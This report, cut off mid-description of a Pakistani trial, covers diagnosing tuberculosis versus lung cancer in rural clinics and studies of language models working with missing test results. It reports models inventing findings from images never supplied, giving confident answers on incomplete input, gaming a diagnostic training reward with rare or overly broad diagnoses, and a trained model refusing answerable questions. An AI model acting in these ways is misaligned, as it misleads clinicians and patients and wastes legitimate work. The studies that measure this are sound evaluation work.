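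An adviser that names two diseases does better, since tuberculosis and lung cancer together account for 55% of the men. But the gain comes partly from the scoring, and the clinician still has to decide what to do. Adding the sputum test improves the diagnosis itself, because naming tuberculosis after a positive result and lung cancer after a negative one would be right for at least 505 of the 1,000 men.

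The limit applies to a fixed set of findings, so a good adviser should suggest ways to add to them. The clinician could ask whether the man has had tuberculosis before or lives with someone who has it, and could feel his neck and armpits for swollen lymph nodes. Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, cite a likelihood ratio for tuberculosis of 3.19 when nodes are swollen and 0.77 when they are not. Swollen nodes would raise the man's probability of tuberculosis from 40% to 68%, and their absence would lower it to 34%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the figures come from people with HIV and swollen nodes in a smoker could also mean that a cancer has spread, but the examination costs nothing.

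A better model can also show how uncertain its diagnosis is. "Tuberculosis, about 40%; lung cancer, about 15%" is more useful than "likely tuberculosis", because the clinician can see that the leading diagnosis is probably wrong and that she can't ignore the second. Experiments can measure how often models do this.

Finally, the model can suggest a test that the clinic could realistically get. The battery-powered tuberculosis test is an obvious candidate, but in November 2026 researchers were still investigating its use in high-burden countries, including South Africa (Scott, Theron and colleagues, 2026, *Novel near-point of care nucleic acid amplification tests (NPOC NAAT) for TB*). Even older rapid tests were used at diagnosis in only 54% of new tuberculosis cases worldwide in 2024 (Luukinen, 2026, *Rapid Molecular Diagnostics of Tuberculosis*).

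### How likely is likely enough to treat?

A clinician can treat without being certain of the diagnosis if the probability of disease is above the treatment threshold, the point above which treating does more good than harm. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the idea in 1975. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the derivation.

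Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not, both compared with leaving that person untreated. Treatment then has an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*. The two are equal at the threshold:

*pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*, so *p* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

If treating a man with tuberculosis does seven times as much good as treating a man without it does harm, the treatment threshold is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. The patient with the cough has a 40% chance of tuberculosis, well above the threshold, so a clinician who had to choose between treating him and doing nothing should treat him.

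The difficulty is choosing *H* and *B*. De Rooij and colleagues found that the threshold for treating tuberculosis was around 2% to 3% when calculated from deaths and illness, but most doctors said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%. In a Rwandan study, health professionals gave a threshold of 52.5% when asked directly. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the risks was 2.8%, or 11.9% after including cost and the regret they would feel at causing harm.

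Doctors may be too cautious. They seem to mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than one caused by untreated disease, even though the second is more likely. But a calculation can also leave out real harms. For this man, *H* should include the risk that months of tuberculosis drugs will delay a cancer diagnosis, since a quarter of the men without tuberculosis have cancer. *A 10-year retrospective study of lung cancer in Uganda* found that health workers had first diagnosed a significant proportion of lung cancer patients with tuberculosis, which delayed the correct diagnosis.

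When a test is available, it is worth doing only if the result could move the patient across the treatment threshold. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore gives two more thresholds. Below the testing threshold, even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, even a negative result would leave it likely enough to treat anyway. Bayes' rule gives both:

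Odds at the testing threshold = treatment threshold odds ÷ likelihood ratio of a positive result

Odds at the test-treatment threshold = treatment threshold odds ÷ likelihood ratio of a negative result

With Xpert Ultra and a treatment threshold of 12.5%, these come to about 1% and 59%. The man's probability of tuberculosis is between them, so he should have the test. If the right treatment threshold is 2.5%, the upper limit falls to 21%. A negative result would still leave him at 6%, which is above the treatment threshold, so he would get tuberculosis drugs whatever the result. He might still need the test to show whether his tuberculosis resists rifampicin, one of the main drugs, or to strengthen the case for looking for cancer.

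Test results are not always a clear yes or no, either. Xpert Ultra can report a "trace" of the bacterium, and Cochrane found that only 38.8% of trace results were true positives. A test's best cut-off depends on the patient's pre-test probability, and Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating the test's accuracy as fixed leads clinicians to test too little.

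### When the test is a journey away

A clinician without the test must choose between referring the patient for it, treating and waiting. Referral leaves the patient with much of the cost. He may need a bus fare, a place to sleep and a relative to go with him, and may lose several days' wages. De Rooij and colleagues note that a test with a significant cost or risk of its own may not be worth doing even when the patient's probability of disease lies between the two thresholds.

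To include travel, let *C* be the total cost of the journey to the patient, measured in the same units as *H* and *B*. If the only question is tuberculosis, referring him is better than waiting when:

sensitivity × *pB* − (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)*H* > *C*

It is better than treating him at once when:

specificity × (1 − *p*)*H* − (1 − sensitivity) × *pB* > *C*

The left-hand side of the second condition is the harm avoided by not treating people who don't have tuberculosis, minus the benefit lost by people whose tuberculosis the test misses. Again suppose that the benefit is seven times the harm and the hospital uses Xpert Ultra.

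| Cost of the journey | Wait if tuberculosis is below | Refer between | Treat at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% and 59% | 59% |
| Half of *H* | 9% | 9% and 28% | 28% |
| More than three-quarters of *H* | 12.5% | never | 12.5% |

The man should therefore go for the test if the hospital is next door. If the burden of the journey is half that of an unnecessary course of treatment, the clinic should start treatment instead. At 40%, treatment becomes the better choice once the burden of the journey exceeds about 0.3 of *H*. Two patients with identical findings can need different advice because one lives on a bus route, and an adviser without this information can't give the right answer to both. Where a courier is available, sending the sputum lowers *C* because the patient doesn't have to travel.

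The calculation is different for cancer because the clinic can't treat it and can only refer the man or wait. Referral is worthwhile if the chance of cancer, multiplied by the chance that he gets a diagnosis and treatment, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds *C*, the cost of the journey. British guidance supports urgent referral when a patient coughs up blood without a known cause, although the reported cancer risk with this symptom is only 2.4%. Bradley and colleagues found a risk of 2.9% in such patients even after a clear X-ray. This man's risk is 15%, but if only half of those who set out reach treatment, the benefit has to be more than 13 times *C*. A clinician should ring ahead if she can, since the hospital may have no CT scanner.

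The formulas also assume that patients come back for their results. Otieno, Were and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of rapid nucleic acid amplification tests for tuberculosis on patient outcomes* that Xpert Ultra probably speeds up diagnosis and treatment, but that clinics lose track of more patients when they use it than when they use microscopy. They found no data comparing cure rates with Xpert Ultra to those with microscopy or culture.

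### Why hospital probabilities mislead in a village

These calculations all start from a pre-test probability, which varies from place to place. In an 11-country study, *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra versus mycobacterial growth indicator tube liquid culture*, 25% of adults with symptoms of tuberculosis had the disease. In *Pulmonary Tuberculosis Detection with MiniDock MTB Using Swab Samples*, which enrolled outpatients in seven countries including Nigeria and Uganda, the figure was 16.4%. If the man's pre-test probability were 16.4% instead of 40%, a positive Xpert Ultra result would mean a 77% chance of tuberculosis instead of 92%.

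The rate of lung cancer varies even more between settings. In Leeds, 1.3% of the people with symptoms were diagnosed with it within a year. Among British primary care patients with a persistent cough, the figure is below 1 in 200, according to *The incidence of lung cancer amongst primary care chest radiograph referrals*. Chest specialists see a much higher rate because people whose coughs go away never reach the hospital and general practitioners treat many of the simpler cases themselves.

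Suppose 30% of coughing patients in a referral hospital have lung cancer, compared with 2% in a village clinic, and a set of symptoms multiplies the odds by five. A patient with those symptoms has a 68% chance of cancer in the hospital and a 9% chance in the village. An adviser who has learned only from the hospital would greatly overestimate the risk in the village, even with a perfect understanding of the symptoms. If both frequencies are known, the adviser can easily correct the estimate by multiplying the hospital's post-test odds by the village's pre-test odds and dividing by the hospital's pre-test odds, but often nobody has measured the village figure.

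A disease may be more or less common in a language model's training text than among a clinic's patients. A model trained mostly on text about patients in rich countries might therefore suggest cancer too often and tuberculosis too rarely. Local experience can also mislead, as it did when clinicians mistook the Ugandan patients' cancers for tuberculosis.

A test's accuracy can also change between settings, so correcting the starting probability may not be enough. Hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Grigore and colleagues expect imaging to have lower sensitivity but higher specificity in primary care. Their review includes an AI program for finding lung nodules, trained on hospital X-rays that included more cancer than a general practitioner would see. On 5,722 X-rays ordered by British general practitioners, only 5.6% of its positive results were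 correct. Previous treatment can also affect accuracy. *Interpreting Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra in a High-Risk Tuberculosis Referral Cohort in Taiwan* reports that the test's specificity was 92.8% in people referred through screening or because of their risk, but 59.6% in people who had already had treatment or were still having it.

### When treating without a test is sound

Treating without confirmation is sometimes the right decision even where the test is available. Decroo and colleagues discuss 90 HIV-positive patients in Uganda who started tuberculosis treatment after negative sputum microscopy. Fifty of them had no Xpert test, although the clinic could do it. The version then in use detected only 61% of cases in such patients, so a negative result was weak evidence against the disease. Using a treatment threshold of 12% from Rwanda, Decroo and colleagues estimated that testing no longer helped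 in deciding whether to treat once the probability of tuberculosis passed 28%.

The average patient there had about a 17% chance of having tuberculosis, so most of them should have had the test. But half of the untested patients had signs of tuberculosis outside the lungs, compared with 17% of the tested ones. Swollen lymph nodes alone would raise a patient's chance of having tuberculosis from 17% to about 40%, and treating such a patient at once was reasonable.

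Severe illness lowers the treatment threshold further because delay is more harmful. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians considered hypothetical patients with HIV and chose whether to test, treat or do neither. The treatment threshold was 74.5% for a stable outpatient with possible lung tuberculosis, 3.4% for an unstable patient in hospital, and close to zero for an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis. A health worker in a rural post who suspects meningitis should therefore not delay available treatment to confirm the cause.

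For less urgent illness, treating without a test is sound when the probability of disease is above the treatment threshold and the patient can't get the test or it costs too much for what it would add. The treatment also has to be available and reasonably safe. The man with the cough may well meet these conditions for tuberculosis drugs if he can't get a sputum test, though the threshold for stable outpatients in the HIV study suggests that many doctors would hesitate to treat him.

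Starting the drugs doesn't lower his 15% chance of cancer. The clinician should record the diagnosis as unconfirmed, refer him to be checked for cancer if the journey is worthwhile, and otherwise set a date to see him again. If he is still losing weight at that visit, tuberculosis is less likely to be the whole explanation, although drug resistance or missed doses could also be the cause. If he doesn't return, the clinic may never learn which disease he had.

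## How language models behave when results are missing

A missing test limits what any adviser can diagnose, but advice within that limit can still be good or bad. For the man with the cough, good advice would list the right possibilities, make clear how uncertain they are, and not describe an X-ray he never had. Researchers have tested language models on each of these, mostly using written cases or hospital patients. Their results therefore show how models handle gaps in information, but not how often those gaps would cause problems in a rural clinic.

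### The opening list

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The newest models, from 2025, included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. In each case, a model first read about the patient and had to pick out every condition that belonged in the differential diagnosis. It then chose tests, gave a final diagnosis and planned treatment, with everything from the earlier stages still available to it.

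Many of the models failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. But when given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group that led the study.

The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is because Rao and colleagues used a strict scoring rule. The questions told models to select all the options that applied, and an answer failed if it missed any correct option or included any incorrect one. For example, a model that judges each of ten conditions correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, would fail 80% of such questions (1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.803). The rule also treats all mistakes alike, so a list that leaves out meningitis fails just as a list that adds a harmless extra condition does.

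On the study's ordinary measure of accuracy, the models scored between 81% and 90% across all questions, but they scored about 21 percentage points lower on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis. This weakness is real but much smaller than the failure rates suggest. The models had to say which conditions to consider, not which one the patient had, so the limit that missing tests place on accuracy doesn't excuse it.

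Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas a physician would keep several possibilities open. Their scores don't establish this, since a model that listed too many conditions would also fail, and no physicians took the same test. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably held some models back. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did better overall, but differential diagnosis was still their weakest task.

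In a rural clinic, with no later test results to correct it, the opening list may be all the clinician has to treat from.

### What each kind of result is worth

In one experiment in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), the models Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 received a patient's details a few at a time. Across three collections of cases, accuracy rose roughly linearly as the details accumulated. This suggests that in a clinic without a laboratory, asking the patient a few more questions would help even when much other information is missing.

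*MedClarify* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, on published cases and examination questions with one kind of information removed at a time. Removing laboratory results lowered the model's accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and removing imaging lowered it by 16.6. Removing symptoms or the physical examination lowered it by only about 7 points each.

Accuracy therefore fell most when the missing results were the kinds that rural clinics most often lack. The drops would probably be smaller for ordinary patients, since the diagnosis in published cases often depends on a striking test result. The drops also don't necessarily reflect a weakness in the model, because a doctor would lose accuracy without the results too, and these figures don't measure how much.

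A study from a lung clinic in Turkey gives a better idea of how much of the shortfall comes from the model itself. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026) enrolled 120 adults with respiratory complaints in late 2025. A lung specialist examined each patient and filled in a detailed form covering symptoms, smoking, exposure to smoke from cooking fuel, other illnesses and examination findings. Three other specialists, who never met the patients, each had to give one diagnosis per patient from the form and the chest X-ray. Three language models did the same.

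The reference diagnosis was the one that at least two of the three specialists agreed on. ChatGPT-5.2 matched it in 65% of patients, Microsoft Copilot in 63% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 48%. The specialist who had examined the patients matched it in 91%. Missing tests can't explain most of that difference, because the three specialists who set the reference diagnosis had no more information than the models did.

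Only four patients had pneumonia, and all three models matched the reference diagnosis in at least three of them. ChatGPT and Copilot missed all three patients with a reference diagnosis of lung cancer. One of the paper's tables shows Gemini identifying one of the three, but another shows that it never diagnosed lung cancer.

Three patients are too few to estimate a failure rate, and because the model could give only one diagnosis, it might have ranked cancer second without being able to report it. The reference diagnosis was also only the specialists' opinion, with no biopsy required to confirm it. Even so, missing lung cancer is the kind of mistake that would matter most for the man with the cough. A rural post would give the model less information, since it would have no X-ray and briefer notes.

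Researchers would have to give a model the same respiratory cases with and without CT, biomarker or bronchoscopy results to find out what those results add to its advice. Bektaş Aksoy and colleagues did not make this comparison. No study that makes it has been found, though one may exist.

### Do models notice that something is missing?

Lower accuracy would do less harm if models also became less confident. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, added warnings to 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest was that there might not be enough information to make a diagnosis with certainty. The warnings barely changed the models' answers. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy.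 The stated confidence of two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, was a poorer guide to how often they were right.

This is weak evidence that models ignore missing information, because the questions were complete and a model was right to keep its answer despite a false warning. In a second test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and some models still chose a wrong disease with high confidence. But the patient description was still complete, so the supposedly safe option wasn't really true either.

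*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives a more favourable result. A medical model chose a diagnosis and stated its confidence for each of 45 artificial cases, some with information missing. Its confidence fell when information was missing. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the correct one about 88% of the time. The model did worst, and was overconfident, when the evidence was moderate and conflicting, as it often is in primary care.

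*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested the newest models in any of these experiments. Afrasyab, a physician, took 50 health conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would point out the gap, ask a question or qualify its advice. Other language models judged whether each reply did so. In a separate test, Afrasyab removed the patient description from 100 examination questions and added an option saying there was not enough information to answer. The table shows how often each model gave a confident answer anyway.

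| Model | Half the message deleted | Patient description removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 15% |

The first column leaves out each model's verdicts on replies from its own company's model. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, its own rate was 14%, less than half the rate the other three judges gave it.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in conversation but had the highest rate on the examination questions, although the samples were small and the differences in the second column could be due to chance. All four models answered at least 92% of the intact questions correctly, so medical knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will respond well when information is missing.

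The conversation rates are probably too low. Two independent clinicians judged 52% and 70% of a sample of 50 replies appropriate, while the four judging models approved between 66% and 84%. Afrasyab's deletions were also easy to spot, since 24 of the 33 distinct messages in that sample broke off mid-word, whereas a clinician's note that never mentions weight loss looks complete. But 14 of the 33 messages were still answerable after the cut, so some of the confident replies may have been reasonable.

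A model that always asked for more information would score well on a test that only rewards asking, but it would be useless in a clinic. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests for this problem using clinical scoring systems, which add up points for a patient's features to guide a decision. A missing item matters only if it could change the decision. Suppose a clinic refers patients who score three or more. If a patient already has four points, the clinician can refer without knowing the last item. If the patient has two points and the last item is worth one, the decision depends on it.

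Models were almost perfect when they had every item of information. When items were missing, models that were better at identifying cases they couldn't decide tended to do worse on cases they could, and no prompt wording removed this trade-off. When models reasoned step by step, 82% of their errors came from filling in the missing value. Requiring a tuberculosis test is also bad advice if the clinician should treat the patient whatever the result.

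### Findings that nobody supplied

Some models describe an image that nobody gave them and reason from the description, which Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named mirage reasoning in *Mirage*. Their team at Stanford University wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models without any images. A typical question was what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned that the image was missing or expressed uncertainty.

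All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a chest X-ray and found it normal. Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on the left side of a brain. Adding an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

The invented findings also tended towards disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any image. The model often answered "normal", but overall it named a disease more often. These diseases included heart attacks and skin cancers that would need urgent action.

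Models can even score well on medical image tests without the images. When Asadi and colleagues left the images out of six tests of questions about images or videos, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual score. They then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, and its scores fell on all three tests they tried. The researchers suspect that a model proceeding as if it had the image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing. They have not shown how this works inside the model.

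The higher score wouldn't help a clinic, because a patient's notes don't contain the patterns that test writers leave in their questions. The team made the same point by training a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, examined what determines the diagnosis a model invents when an image is missing. Vohra gave the models a patient's age, sex and race and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a mole. The prompts included a statement that one image was attached, but none was. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 3,900 times, using a form in which they could leave the diagnosis field empty.

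*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models invented a diagnosis about 18% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely between models. Based on Vohra's figures, GPT-5.4 appears to have named a disease in about half of its answers, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in fewer than 1%. Claude invented diagnoses mostly for a few kinds of patient. It diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in 94 of 100 answers about a 65-year-old white man's "skin mole", but never when Vohra changed the words to "skin lesion".

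For 32-year-old Black patients, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis from the missing chest X-ray 77% of the time. Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black American adults than in other Americans. Vohra can't tell whether the model had absorbed a bias or a real difference in how common the disease is. But even a real difference wouldn't justify a diagnosis without an image, and US rates would be a poor guide in an African clinic, where a patient might instead have tuberculosis, which can look similar on an X-ray. Mistaking tuberculosis for sarcoidosis could be dangerous because doctors often treat sarcoidosis with steroids, which can make untreated tuberculosis worse.

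In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. Clinicians would miss that warning if software copied only the diagnosis into the patient's record.

These experiments are less relevant to a rural post than their alarming examples suggest. Both studies used questions that implied an image existed, but a health worker with no X-ray machine has no reason to ask a model to read an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in ordinary chat programs than when they used the same models through an API, until they added a line saying there was an attachment. The most likely danger is that a photograph of a rash or an old X-ray film fails to upload over a weak connection, but the app's message to the model still says it arrived.

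Models can also invent findings in plain text. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from Penda's urban Kenyan clinics, where an earlier version of the company's tool ran on GPT-4o in 2024. They found false or invented content in 50 of the tool's responses. Eight of these contradicted the clinician's notes, including one that reported no signs of dehydration when the notes did not mention hydration. Such errors were rare, but an invented normal finding is hard to spot because it gives no one a reason to check again.

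### Why training allows mirages, and what it costs to remove them

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train models. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer *A* when it has a question *Q* and an image *V*. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is:

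*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, so the difference *I* is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, *I* is close to zero, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. The usual training examples also never include a missing or mismatched image, so the model gets no practice at pointing this out.

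To give models that practice, they trained them on 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The models had to answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the other three. Across ten open models, this training cut the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18%. Black images no longer produced any mirages, and most of the remaining ones came from wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray.

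The training also made models decline to answer when they had the right image. One model did so in 3.5% to 25% of such cases, depending on the random starting point of the training run. At the upper end, a health worker would get no answer to one in four questions asked with the right image.

### "Not done" and silence

A note that doesn't mention a CT scan could mean that the scan was normal and nobody copied the result in, that the clinician thought a scan unnecessary, or that the nearest scanner is a day away. A language model can't distinguish these cases unless someone records the reason.

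Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Mind the data gap*, tested whether it helps to tell a model which test results are missing. They gave ten models up to 29 laboratory results for each of 5,000 hospital patients and asked how likely the patient was to die in hospital, stay more than a week or return within 30 days. One version of the prompt left out any test without a result, and another listed it as "not measured during observation window". They also tried telling the models to consider why measurements might be missing.

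The change affected all the models, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, got better at predicting long stays and worse at predicting deaths. Telling Qwen 3 14B, another small model, to think about missing results raised the error in its stated probabilities by more than half. Larger models tended to gain more from the added information than smaller ones, though most of the differences in the analysis by size were not statistically significant.

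Even a clear benefit might not have carried over to a rural clinic, because a missing test means something different there. In a hospital, doctors usually order a test because they are worried about something, so its absence can be reassuring. Kobayashi and colleagues found that a simple statistical model predicted better when it included which tests were missing. In a rural clinic, a missing troponin result shows only that the clinic can't measure troponin. A model that had learned the hospital pattern might treat "not measured" as a sign that nobody suspected a heart attack.

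Writing "not available at this clinic" should avoid that misunderstanding, but Kobayashi and colleagues did not test that wording, and they studied prognosis rather than diagnosis. Adding it would still be sensible, since it takes a few seconds and a doctor reading the note later would also want to know that the test was unavailable.

### Advice to order tests the clinic lacks

A model can also respond to a missing result by recommending a test that the clinic can't do. This looked like a small problem in the Kenyan audit. Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers found advice that didn't suit the patient's circumstances or the available resources in only 7 of the 1,469 records. They judged 115 responses potentially harmful, and only 3 of those involved inappropriate tests or other investigations.

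But 1,153 of the records described no constraint the model needed to adapt to. The model failed in about 2% of the 316 that did. That is still low, but a rural post would have many more constraints than these clinics. The count of harmful responses may also understate the problem, because a reviewer might well consider a request for an unavailable scan useless rather than harmful.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* used cases written by nurses in three Kenyan counties. The prompt told each model to act as a professor of primary health care in Kenya and give guidance relevant to a community nurse there, but did not list any tests. Kenyan family physicians then rated how well the answers took account of regional, cultural and resource-specific factors. OpenAI's o3 averaged 4.86 out of 5. Local doctors, most with less than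 a year's experience, averaged 4.33 on the same questions.

A general instruction therefore seems to help a lot. But the rating combines culture and region with resources, and the physicians could judge only whether the advice suited Kenyan clinics in general. Advice that suits a typical Kenyan clinic can still be wrong for one whose X-ray machine has broken down.

The obvious remedy is to list the clinic's tests in the prompt. Penda already gives its model such instructions, as described earlier. Results from Uganda also suggest that local detail helps. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), neurologists found that language models' mistakes in prescribing for children with epilepsy reflected Western habits. The researchers turned the mistakes into written corrections and added them to the prompt. In two groups of Ugandan patients, this gave better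 results than prompting the models directly. The corrections concerned drugs, not tests, but a list of tests would work in much the same way. Neither Kenyan study compared the same model with and without such a list, so its effect on advice has not been measured.

A badly worded list could also do harm. A model given only "this clinic has no CT" might stop mentioning CT, even for a man with a weak arm and slurred speech who needs to reach a scanner as fast as possible. The prompt would need to separate tests the clinic can do today from those that require a referral, and preferably state how far the patient would have to travel. Someone would also have to update the list when test kits run out.

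### Newer models, and models trained to seek evidence

Some developers are training models to ask for missing information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with pathology cases, in which a doctor looks at tissue under a microscope and often needs further tests to name the disease. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever earns a high reward. Their model was first given the patient's history and the appearance of the tissue, then listed possible diagnoses and requested tests. Another program supplied the results, and the model gave a final diagnosis.

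Most of the reward depended on where the correct diagnosis appeared in the list. If it was in position *i* of a list of *n*, the reward was:

*e*^(−*i*/τ) ÷ (*e*^(−1/τ) + *e*^(−2/τ) + … + *e*^(−*n*/τ))

The number τ controls how sharply the reward falls with position, and Hua and colleagues set it to 0.8 for the opening list. In a list of three diagnoses, the correct one earned 0.73 if placed first, 0.21 if second and 0.06 if third. A correct diagnosis on its own earned 1, and a list without the correct diagnosis earned nothing. The reward therefore favoured including every serious possibility, but also keeping the list short and in the right order. The model earned a further 0.1 if the tests it requested could distinguish between the diagnoses it had listed.

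Some models exploited the reward by adding rare diseases to every list, and others by giving categories so broad that they matched almost anything. Hua and colleagues had to add a penalty for both. Their finished model had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It included the correct disease in its opening list more often than much larger reasoning models did, and its final diagnoses were about as accurate as theirs.

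This suggests that training at least partly explains the weakness in Rao and colleagues' results. The method is not yet ready to help a rural clinic, because the test results came from a simulator and the reward ignored whether a clinic could do the test and what the patient would have to pay. A model trained this way for primary care might often request CT scans that the clinic cannot do or the patient cannot afford. Developers could subtract the cost of each test, including travel, from the reward, but that cost would have to vary from clinic to clinic.

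Newer models seem to handle missing results better overall, although progress is uneven. In Rao and colleagues' study, newer versions within a family generally did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never invented a diagnosis in Vohra's study. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, often did in Asadi and colleagues' study, though the two studies used different prompts and scoring. Asadi and colleagues also found that newer versions of a model could have higher mirage rates than older ones.

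The four models that Afrasyab tested in July 2026 were all in use at the same time, yet by his figures one was four times as likely as another to give a confident answer to half a message. Developers have since replaced even those models, and their successors may well do better again. A clinic choosing a tool therefore needs results for the exact model inside it, and new results whenever the supplier changes that model.

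## Whether less experienced clinicians catch the model's errors

Any model will give some wrong advice, and the current case for using these tools depends on the clinician noticing it. Several research teams have measured how people respond to wrong AI advice. They recruited doctors, medical students and laypeople, but not clinical officers or community health workers, so their results apply only roughly to rural posts.

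### Why a novice may be pulled further

A model's advice usually comes with reasons, which an expert can check. Suppose the advice to a chest physician is that the man with the cough probably has tuberculosis because he has lost weight and is coughing up blood. She knows that lung cancer also causes both, so these symptoms don't help her tell the two diseases apart. A health worker who has treated many people for tuberculosis but has never seen a confirmed lung cancer may take each symptom as further evidence of tuberculosis. Orson Xu, who led a dermatology study discussed below, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as a reason to believe the answer.

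Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, put this idea into a formula. They consider a question with five possible answers and a model that is right 73% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other four answers. A reader who sees the model's recommendation then weighs the answers like this:

Weight of the recommended answer = prior probability × 0.73 × *e*^(λ*q*)

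Weight of each other answer = prior probability × 0.27 ÷ 4

Dividing each weight by the total gives the reader's new probabilities. Here *q* is how convincing the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly the reader responds to *q*. The model writes its explanation from the same information that produced its answer, so Khanna and colleagues assume that wrong answers come with explanations just as convincing, on average, as right ones. If so, how convincing an explanation seems is no evidence of whether the answer is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and λ should be zero.

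Suppose a clinician thinks the correct diagnosis is 60% likely and gives four others 10% each, and the model recommends one of those four. If she ignores the explanation and weighs the recommendation by the model's record, her estimate for the correct diagnosis falls to 30% and her estimate for the recommended one rises to 55%. If a fluent explanation doubles the weight she gives the recommendation, the estimates become 20% and 71%. A sensible clinician will therefore sometimes follow bad advice from a generally good model, and the explanation increases her confidence in that advice without justification. An expert can do better because she may find a false step in the reasoning and discount the advice.

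A test can also reveal the model's error to a clinician who isn't an expert. A negative sputum test would lower the man's probability of tuberculosis to 6%, however convincing the model's argument for it. A clinic without the test would have no result to contradict that argument. But contrary evidence may not always be enough. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classification of patients over what they had seen themselves, including one in which the treatment had no effect.

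### Doctors and students given wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 registered physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had inserted deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in marked the answers for the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

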